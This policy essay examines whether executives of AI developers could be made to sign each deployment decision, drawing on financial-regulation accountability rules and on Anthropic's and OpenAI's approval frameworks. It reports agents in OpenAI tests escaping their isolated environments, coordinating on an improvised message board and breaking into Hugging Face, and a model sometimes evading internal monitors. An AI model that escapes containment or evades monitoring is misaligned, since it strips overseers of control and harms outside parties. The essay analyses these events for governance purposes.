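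Prosecutors have used the responsible officer doctrine sparingly. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company gave thousands of people salmonella. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each of them to three months in jail. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but one judge dissented because he thought the Constitution forbade imprisoning people without proof of a guilty mind. It is hard to measure whether the doctrine has made food safer, because it covers the whole industry and there are no similar companies outside it to compare.

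### Does accountability improve judgment?

Even without the threat of punishment, people may decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. Under others, it has no effect or makes judgment worse.

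People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out.

People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to say it, while those who had already committed themselves looked for arguments in their own defence. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), participants chose a product to invest in, learned that it was doing badly, and then divided up more money. Those who expected to be judged on their reasoning put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results.

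Accountability can also make people too thorough. In other experiments, Tetlock found that accountable participants gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they did not want to be caught ignoring anything.

People usually sign a document after it is finished, when they have often made up their minds. According to these findings, that is the wrong time to encourage self-criticism. A chief executive who hears in January that the audit committee will question her about the accounts in March will probably think about them more carefully than one who is handed the accounts to sign in March. However, most participants in these experiments were students with little at stake, while an executive has lawyers and colleagues who may correct or reinforce her errors.

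### The study about signing first

In a 2012 study, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman claimed that people lie less on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. This seemed an easy way to make people honest, and government agencies began to try it.

The study reported two laboratory experiments and one with an insurance company. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Seventy-nine per cent of those who signed at the bottom claimed more than they had earned, compared with 37 per cent of those who signed at the top. The insurance experiment used 13,488 car policies. Customers had a reason to understate how far they drove, and those who signed at the top reported about 10 per cent more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

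The same five researchers, with two others, later failed to reproduce the effect. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), they reported running five similar experiments with 4,559 participants and directly repeating one of the original experiments with 1,235. The position of the signature made no difference to honesty in any of them.

In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the 2012 study the following month.

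The study's claim, and the experiments that failed to confirm it, concerned where on the form people sign. One of the original experiments did include a group that signed nothing, but the retraction makes that comparison unreliable too. The episode therefore doesn't show whether signing changes behaviour at all, or whether an executive will behave differently when his signature exposes him to prison.

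A large experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a personal commitment matters. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could cheat on a tax. Some first made one of 21 promises to be honest, and others made none. Ten promises raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. The wording of a commitment therefore seems to matter, at least when small sums are at stake and nobody is pressing the person to lie.

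### Scapegoats

Naming one person can let others escape blame. A whole board may approve a risky project, and the regulator may then fine the manager whose statement of responsibilities mentions it. TSB's board, for example, had approved the move to the new computer system over which Abarca was fined. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift away from collective responsibility. Most firms told the PRA that individual responsibility complemented the board's, although a few reported tension between the two.

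The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca, so the bank did not escape punishment. Before these rules existed, people with less power often took the blame. At HealthSouth, the finance chiefs and their staff pleaded guilty, while the chief executive was acquitted at his criminal trial. A rule that names the senior person before anything goes wrong makes it harder to blame a convenient junior afterwards, but it is fair only if the named person has the authority and the money to prevent the harm.

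The risk of blame may also keep good candidates away. In 2020, the PRA had no figures that could settle this, and most firms said they could still recruit the people they needed. By 2026, several firms were telling the government that Britain's rules on individual accountability put off foreign candidates, especially Americans.

### Paperwork

The evidence for defensive paperwork is stronger. Besides its senior managers, a British firm must assess every employee who could do serious harm and certify each year that he is fit for the job. The firm signs the certificate, and the employee does not vouch for anything. Firms complained that the rule required thousands of assessments a year. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, published in April 2026, several said the certificate had become a formality that added nothing to what was already in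 their own records.

The government decided to remove this requirement from the law and set a target of halving the regime's burden. A bill to do so went to Parliament in May. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to end the certification of about 139,000 people and to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulators instead of asking for approval. The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the changes would save about 53 per cent of this (Katten, *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms*, 2026). The regulators hope to bring in the final rules in the second half of 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

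After ten years, the regulators want to keep senior managers personally responsible, with a duty to take reasonable steps, but abolish the many certificates for staff below them. This suggests that they value responsibility at the top more than the certificates, though other motives may have played a part, since the firms that asked for the change would save money and the government wanted to promote growth. A minority of those consulted warned that the change would weaken accountability among the staff below senior managers.

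Under another proposal, firms would no longer have to send the regulators revised statements of responsibilities, though they would still have to keep their own copies up to date. An investigator would then depend more on the firm's copy, which the firm could destroy, as John Poindexter destroyed the only signed copy of a finding. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that the FCA also wants to let firms make more use of delegation and layers of management to demonstrate accountability. This might reduce pointless checking by people at the top, or bring back the excuse that somebody lower down was in charge.

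### Deliberate ignorance

An executive whose guilt depends on what he knows may prefer not to know. Experiments suggest many people avoid such knowledge even when they face no penalty. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined studies in which 6,531 participants could find out, usually for free, whether a decision that benefited them would harm someone else. About 40 per cent chose not to find out. Participants acted generously less often when they could avoid the information than when they were given it.

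Courts can partly counter deliberate ignorance by letting jurors treat it as knowledge, as the judge did at Ebbers's trial. But the Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that the person must have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A merely incurious executive does not meet this test, and if his subordinates keep the warning signs from him, he may never form the suspicion it requires.

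The wording of a signed statement can reduce a chief executive's incentive to stay uninformed. One who signs "To my knowledge, the tanks are safe" is better protected by knowing little. If the statement is instead "I have read the inspection report of 3 March and discussed its findings with the chief engineer", the engineer can say whether it is true, and somebody has to write an inspection report. But if the inspectors left out a rusting tank, the chief executive can sign truthfully without preventing the leak.

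## What do executives of AI developers already have to sign or approve?

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI approve the release of new models, but as of December 2026 neither company's published policy requires them to sign the decision. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with another officer, and OpenAI's can delegate it. California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice impose duties on companies, and neither appears to require a named officer's signature. A 2024 California bill would have required one, but the governor vetoed it.

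### Publishing, approving, certifying and paying

Suppose a frontier developer builds a model that can find security flaws in banking software. In January the company publishes a policy promising to test such models before releasing them. In March the chief executive reads the test results and decides to release the model. In December the head of safety signs a certification that the company ran every test it promised. The following year thieves use the model to rob a bank, and a court orders the company to pay damages.

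Any of these steps can happen without the others. A company can publish a good policy and ignore it. The chief executive can approve a release without leaving a record. The head of safety can truthfully certify that staff ran every test, even if the tests missed the danger. A court can make the company pay even if nobody signed anything, and the executives who released the model may lose nothing themselves.

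A presidential finding most resembles the chief executive's decision in March. Companies have mostly made their own rules for that decision.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company's experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticisms and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for developing and releasing models can go ahead. They then send their decision and the papers to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

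This procedure would leave good evidence of who decided. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so nobody could get rid of it the way John Poindexter got rid of the December 1985 finding. The policy doesn't require a signature, which would add little proof that the two officers had approved the report.

The policy is less clear about who approves a particular model. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rule on the chief executive's approval mentions only Risk Reports. If he approved a report in March that included plans for a stronger model, and the company released that model in May, he might not have to decide again, and his March approval would work like a broad finding. The Responsible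 Scaling Officer has a separate duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

Between reports, Anthropic can also deploy models that only its own staff use. In the next report, the company must explain how it made the more important of these deployment decisions and whether they still look reasonable. Unlike a retroactive finding, this later review is not meant to approve the decisions.

The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the two officers have made it, but they must approve the report themselves if "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major role in the decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of the February 2026 version by the research group GovAI, describes the board's approval as necessary when a decision is "partly based" on such an argument. The July text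 sets a higher threshold for requiring approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two officers who make the decision, also interprets the policy and so probably has a say in whether the decision goes to the board.

The two officers often approve a judgment rather than a test result. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Proof that an executive approved such a conclusion does not show that it was sound.

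Outsiders normally see a redacted report. Anthropic must get an independent review only if a model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust demands one. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may appear after the model is in use. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

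Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. President Reagan's Directive 286 had a similar weakness, though a president could have changed it without a board's consent.

### How OpenAI approves a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each deployment the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

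OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasons. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. An investigator could therefore learn what the advisers had recommended. But the rules on decision-making do not require whoever makes the final decision to record it, or the chief executive to put a delegation in writing. If a release went badly, the chief executive could claim that somebody else had approved it, and investigators might find the same gap as in the CIA's records on interrogation. OpenAI may keep better records than its framework requires.

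OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, goes further on paper, committing the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that conclusion. An investigator could later compare this record with what happened. But the framework gives responsibility to companies: OpenAI OpCo for the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland for the European code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks in Europe. A model whose risks are acceptable "may be approved", but the details of who approves it are in the *Preparedness Framework*.

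On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that older framework, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the older framework, classing a new model as OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. No replacement appears to have come out by the end of November.

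OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, outlines the new approach, in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before outsiders can use it. Internal use is therefore a separate decision, which matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. But the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review every covered deployment. The weaker wording could be loose drafting, but if it describes the new rule, OpenAI's leaders have more freedom to decide alone.

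| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or somebody he designates |
| Who advises? | Internal experts and staff reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group |
| What is the board's part? | It must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | It can review and reverse decisions |
| What must the company write down? | A Risk Report every three to six months | The advisers' reasons and a justification for accepting the risk |
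| Must anyone sign? | The policy requires no signature | Neither framework requires a signature |
| What do outsiders see? | A redacted report, and sometimes an independent review | Published results and reasoning, sometimes redacted |

Google DeepMind and Microsoft described comparable arrangements in frameworks they published in February 2025. Google left approval to internal councils, and Microsoft left it to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Either company may have changed its rules since. The heads of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft do sign certifications every quarter under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but these cover what the companies tell investors, not whether a model is safe to release.

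### California: publish the policy and keep to it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires each large AI developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the act as the first American law to make large AI developers publish how they try to prevent public safety risks. OpenAI defines catastrophic risks as including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

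Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, listed the bill's other main duties. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before it deploys a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must also give the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report violations or serious dangers. A developer that breaks the commitments in its framework faces a fine.

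Like findings sent to the intelligence committees, these reports tell officials outside the organisation about risks that the public can't see. The reports summarise the danger, but the law does not appear to require them to name the person who accepted it. It also doesn't seem to require any officer to sign the framework, the summaries or the deployment decision.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This partly serves the purpose of a certification, since a company that falsely claims to have run its promised tests can be fined even if no officer signed the claim. But a certification forces somebody to make the claim. Under SB 53, a company that skipped a test can avoid making a false statement by not mentioning the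 test, though it may still be breaking its framework.

The company pays the fine, which is at most $1 million for each violation. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue could pay that easily. The protection for employees may matter more in practice. An engineer who knows that the chief executive released a model against the company's own policy can lawfully tell the state, and she can compare the decision with the company's written framework.

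California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. The case shows that a state can try to hold a developer responsible for its conduct even if nobody signed a decision. Holding individual executives responsible is harder, because a plaintiff would normally have to show what each one personally did or knew.

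### The signature that California nearly required

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to assess the harm the model might do and the risk that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent it.

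The signing officer also had to describe how he had checked the company's compliance, including what material he had reviewed. This requirement was clever because an officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or lie.

An earlier draft put such certifications under penalty of perjury, a crime. Legislators removed that penalty in August 2024 after AI companies and others objected, leaving civil penalties. An executive who signed carelessly would have damaged his reputation and exposed his company to a lawsuit, but would have had less reason to fear prison.

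SB 1047 required a signed certification of compliance, but it did not require anyone to sign an approval for each release. A chief technology officer could have truthfully signed the certification without taking part in the decision to deploy a particular model, and the chief executive who made that decision might not have signed anything.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is poor evidence that he or the industry found the signature requirement unacceptable. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no equivalent requirement.

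### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York came closer than California to singling out individuals. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state would have known whom to question, but designation alone does not require an officer to sign anything or approve a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53, so the requirement may not have survived. It is also unclear whether Illinois's SB 315 requires an officer's signature, which depends on the bill's final text.

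The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code agrees to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. It normally sends its reasons to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model, so the office is better placed than the Californian authorities to see why a company went ahead.

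The code also calls for companies to divide responsibility for serious risks among the board, the executives and the staff who do the work, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. OpenAI met this provision by assigning oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, not to any one director. AI Act fines for these models likewise fall on the company that provides them. The code does not appear to require an executive's signature to release a model.

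### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

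The chief executives accepted these general commitments by signing, but their signatures do not show that any of them approved a particular model. The reported terms make no officer answerable for each release. No court can enforce the accord. *‘Robust Internal Control’* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

A board committee and an outside auditor could still change how executives behave. A chief executive who knows that an auditor will ask about a release in June has a reason to keep the test results from March. How much this helps depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. OpenAI's first arrangements with outsiders give some indication, though they are separate from a full audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with four research organisations. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented this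 work as supporting its commitments under the accord.

Depending on the project, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should be able to tell what it was not allowed to examine.

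Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the company must be involved before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen access over time.

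These limits make it harder to work out who decided what. In the Iran-Contra affair, investigators relied on notes and messages that officials had not written for them. An assessor who can study a model but cannot read what executives wrote about it may find a danger without learning whether anyone in charge knew about it. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, examines how OpenAI's leaders decide to release a model.

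The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include something close to a certification. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it. A false attestation would be awkward for OpenAI, because Apollo would know what the employee had told it. But OpenAI can keep a damaging fact out of the published findings by declining to attest. The quoted terms make the company responsible for the attestation and do not identify an officer who must give it.

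### What developers propose

Both companies have argued for stricter rules across the industry. Anthropic wants third parties, ideally under national regulation, to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its usage rules. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

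OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November 2026, in an essay credited to Altman, its president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared standards would keep a cautious company from losing ground to a careless one. OpenAI complained that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed similar rules, and that pausing its training in September had been costly.

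Either proposal would give outsiders more power over releases than they have now. In Anthropic's version, a third party could reject a developer's case for safety, whereas the intelligence committees cannot reject a finding. Both proposals concern what the company must show, but neither, as described, would require a particular executive to vouch for it. It is uncertain whether any bill introduced in 2026 would require that or make executives personally liable for a release.

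## Could the law make an AI executive sign each deployment decision?

A law could require the chief executive of a frontier developer to sign each major deployment decision, and most of its parts already exist in other rules. If it covered only public releases, it would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. Requiring a signature before dangerous tests restart after a security incident would have been more likely to prevent the break-in, but might still have failed.

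No federal bill reported in the autumn of 2026 is known to require an AI executive to sign each deployment decision. The duty described below borrows from the presidential finding, the certification of company accounts and Britain's rules for senior managers.

### What the duty would require

The chief executive would have to sign before the company released a model to the public or selected customers, and before its staff began using the model widely. The duty would apply only to models above a set level of danger, such as those that could carry out serious cyberattacks. Withdrawing a model or tightening its safeguards would not need a signature, since the law should not delay a company that is reducing a risk.

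The chief executive could not delegate the signature, because delegating it would let him choose in advance who would take the blame. If he were ill or out of reach, a deputy the board had already approved could sign.

The statement would have to set out:

- what dangerous things the model can do, with the tests and their dates
- which safeguards are in place and how often they failed in testing
- what the testers could not establish
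- which reports the signer read and whom he questioned
- what the company's safety advisers recommended
- every written objection from staff, with the signer's answer

A presidential finding need not record dissent. Recording it would matter a great deal for AI deployment decisions, because an executive who has answered an objection cannot later claim that nobody raised it. Some employees would keep quiet if their names were published, so the public version would have to leave out the names.

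The chief executive would have to sign before anyone used the model. In an emergency, such as when a developer must quickly replace a model that attackers have learned to manipulate, the executive could approve the change orally. Someone would have to write down the decision immediately, and the executive would have to sign within 48 hours, as a President must.

A signed statement could not apply retroactively. If the company released a model on Monday and the chief executive signed on Thursday, the signature would cover only what happened from Thursday on, and the company would have to report the earlier days as a breach. The government would log when each statement arrived, so a company could not backdate one.

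AI products change constantly, so if an executive had to sign for every change, the signature would soon mean nothing. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, shows the kinds of change a law would have to distinguish. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some scores on a health test, which should require only a corrected record. The same day it added information on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, each of which should need its own statement if it is dangerous enough.

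A week later OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was already in use, but an always-on agent may do harm while nobody is watching. A sensible rule would require a new signature when a developer gives a model more freedom to act alone, weakens a safeguard, opens the model to a riskier group of users, or finds it more capable than the last statement described. A statement approving "Astra and products built on it" would have the same fault as a broad finding.

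The board and a government office would receive the full statement, and the public would receive a version without dangerous details. In the United States, the office would probably be the Commerce Department, which several pending proposals would put in charge of AI safety. The office would not have to approve the statement, just as the intelligence committees do not approve findings.

Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency already faces up to five years in prison, so Congress would not need to create a new crime for deliberate lies. To punish carelessness, the law could follow Britain's and fine a signer who had not taken reasonable steps to check. A company that deployed a model without a signature would pay a fine large enough to matter to it.

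### A statement for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a good deal about Astra's dangers, mainly in the system card, in *Path to Astra*, and in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A statement that used only those published facts might read:

> I approved the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Our framework classes this as Critical. We also treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, but it does not reach our High level for improving AI itself. In one set of tests, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. At first, only a small group of testers can use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and we monitor it whenever it uses tools. Its reasoning is harder to monitor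 than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When we pushed it to evade our internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. I judge that our safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. Our Safety Advisory Group recommended [blank]. Staff objected that [blank]. Signed: [blank].

A duty to sign would add a named approver to each deployment decision. The *Safety overview* and *Path to Astra* both use "we" throughout and do not name one.

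The space for objections is blank because the best-known criticism from inside the company was not clearly an objection to the release. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend" of models becoming harder to monitor, but he may still have supported releasing Astra. Under the duty, someone would have had to ask him before the release, along with colleagues who had posted nothing.

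The signer would also have had to be more exact about the future. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that the company did not explain how it might define one. If a chief executive had signed a statement with a numerical limit, he would have to explain himself when the next model exceeded it. Without a number, he would have had to admit that he was releasing Astra before the company had decided how much worse it would let monitoring get.

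OpenAI disclosed most of these facts without any duty to sign. The requirement would make more difference at a company that published less.

### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym exercises to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, programs that act on their own, inside isolated computer environments. It had turned off some safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the exercises.

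According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model that did most of this was a research prototype that only a few employees used, so nobody would have signed a release statement for it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a statement about that model's release would have described the version customers received, with its safeguards on.

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised inside a software store. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the store, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI cut off the agents' access, rebuilt the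 store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

Several triggers could have required a signature in that sequence. To compare their burden, suppose a developer releases 6 dangerous models a year and puts 10 into wide internal use. It runs 40 dangerous tests a week, and its monitors raise 20 alerts a week. One alert a month proves to be a real escape.

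| A signature is due before | Did this happen before the break-in? | Statements a year in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to outsiders | Not for the research model | 6 |
| Wide use by the company's own staff | Probably not, as few employees used it | 10 |
| Every test with safeguards off | Yes, many times | About 2,080 |
| Carrying on after any alert | Yes, on 27 June | About 1,040 |
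| Restarting after a confirmed escape or serious security incident | Yes, on 7 July | 12 |

A signature before every test would have come before the test behind the June alert began, but it would have meant signing about 40 statements a week, usually with no sign of trouble. A signature after every alert would have come on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when there was a specific alert to ask about. But a chief executive who received 20 requests a week, nearly all false alarms, would soon sign without reading. It is better to let junior staff stop a test without asking anyone, and require a signature only to restart it. OpenAI has adopted something like the first half of this rule. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

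If a signer had asked every team on 7 July whether it had seen agents communicate or reach the internet without permission, the team that noticed this in May could have told him, and so could the June responders. A chief executive who just signed what the July responders gave him would have known no more than they did. The statement should therefore require the signer to ask every team that question and record the answers.

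Even a well-informed signer might have let the tests resume. The agents escaped the second time through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, and he could reasonably have believed that the repairs were enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The company learned how much the unsolved tasks had contributed only when it investigated afterwards, so the signer could not have asked about it beforehand.

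Better monitoring might have done more than a signature, because it can catch an agent in the act. OpenAI estimates that its current system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company improved its monitoring for the investigation with the benefit of hindsight.

The signature would have recorded who decided to restart the tests. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". No human directed the break-in, but people chose to resume the tests. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a failure on "autonomous behavior" seems to explain it without identifying anyone responsible. That explanation could give a company's leaders a new kind of deniability. OpenAI already plans to decide who may pause activity after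 a model misbehaves and who may approve restoring it, so a legal duty to name the person who approves a restart would fit those plans.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry therefore left out the advice of 27 June and the response to the outage on 5 July. A government office that received the restart statement could have asked about both.

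### How far a chief executive resembles a president

A president and a chief executive both depend on subordinates who know more than they do and may prefer not to tell them. Either can approve a vague programme and later deny having known the details. Both also work in secret, partly for good reasons. Publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and publishing a finding can endanger agents.

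Congress enforced the first findings by forbidding the CIA to spend public money on covert action without them. A private developer spends its own money, so a legislature would have to forbid the deployment itself, which companies would resist more strongly than a reporting rule. A president gets his authority from voters, while an executive answers to a board and investors, who may care more about sales than about a risk to strangers. Two days before Astra came out, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so the signer would have had a financial reason to sign.

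On the other hand, an executive is easier to punish than a president. The Supreme Court has given former presidents immunity for official acts, but a company's chief executive has none and can face a fine or a trial while still in the job. A signature is therefore more useful to a prosecutor when the signer is an executive. The board can also dismiss the executive immediately, without an impeachment.

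The two also differ in what they can know when they sign. A president orders a covert action to bring about a result he can state plainly, such as a rebel victory. An AI developer does not want its model to attack anyone, and its chief executive has to estimate what millions of users, or the model itself, might do. His signature shows that he accepted a risk. Even if harm follows, the signature does not show that he intended it or judged badly, because a one-in-a-thousand risk sometimes comes true. The list of reports he read and objections he answered would be fairer evidence of his judgment than the outcome.

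### Who has argued for something similar

James Baker, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and later a military appeals judge, wrote the best-known argument for keeping named people answerable for AI, *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020). In it, he looks to arms control and the law of war for guidance. *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI* (Bunnell, 2022) describes Baker's dilemma as how to use the speed and power of AI while people keep control of critical decisions and remain accountable for them.

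Baker was writing about how governments use AI in national security, and applying his reasoning to a company's product release goes a step further. But the duty to sign would be better if it included one of his points. Machines may act within fractions of a second, so he thinks officials must decide beforehand what people and programs may do on their own. A chief executive would have no time to sign a decision while an AI agent was breaking into a server. However, the statement the executive signs could specify the conditions under which the company's systems will stop the model automatically, and the executive would then be answerable for setting them too loosely.

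LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that no law can foresee every situation an AI system will face, and that a clever system will find the gaps. The paper is about governments' use of AI, but the same reasoning supports having an accountable person judge each major deployment at a company.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no independent oversight of their safety decisions. This supports sending the statement outside the company.

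The main federal proposals would create somebody to receive an executive's signed statement. Under the Frontier Act, introduced in July, licensed auditors would assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could also seek civil or criminal penalties against companies that did not comply. Senate negotiators discussed letting the secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A signed statement would be an obvious form of proof.

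Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a 20-year prison term for anyone developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A signing duty would instead let people build and release such a system if they took responsibility for it.

Any of these bills would have trouble becoming law. In September President Trump argued that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

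### Nobody knows enough to sign

No single person understands a frontier model. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* similarly argues that engineers build values into national security AI systems that officials and lawyers may lack the knowledge to test. A chief executive is closer to the engineers but would also be signing for work he could not check himself.

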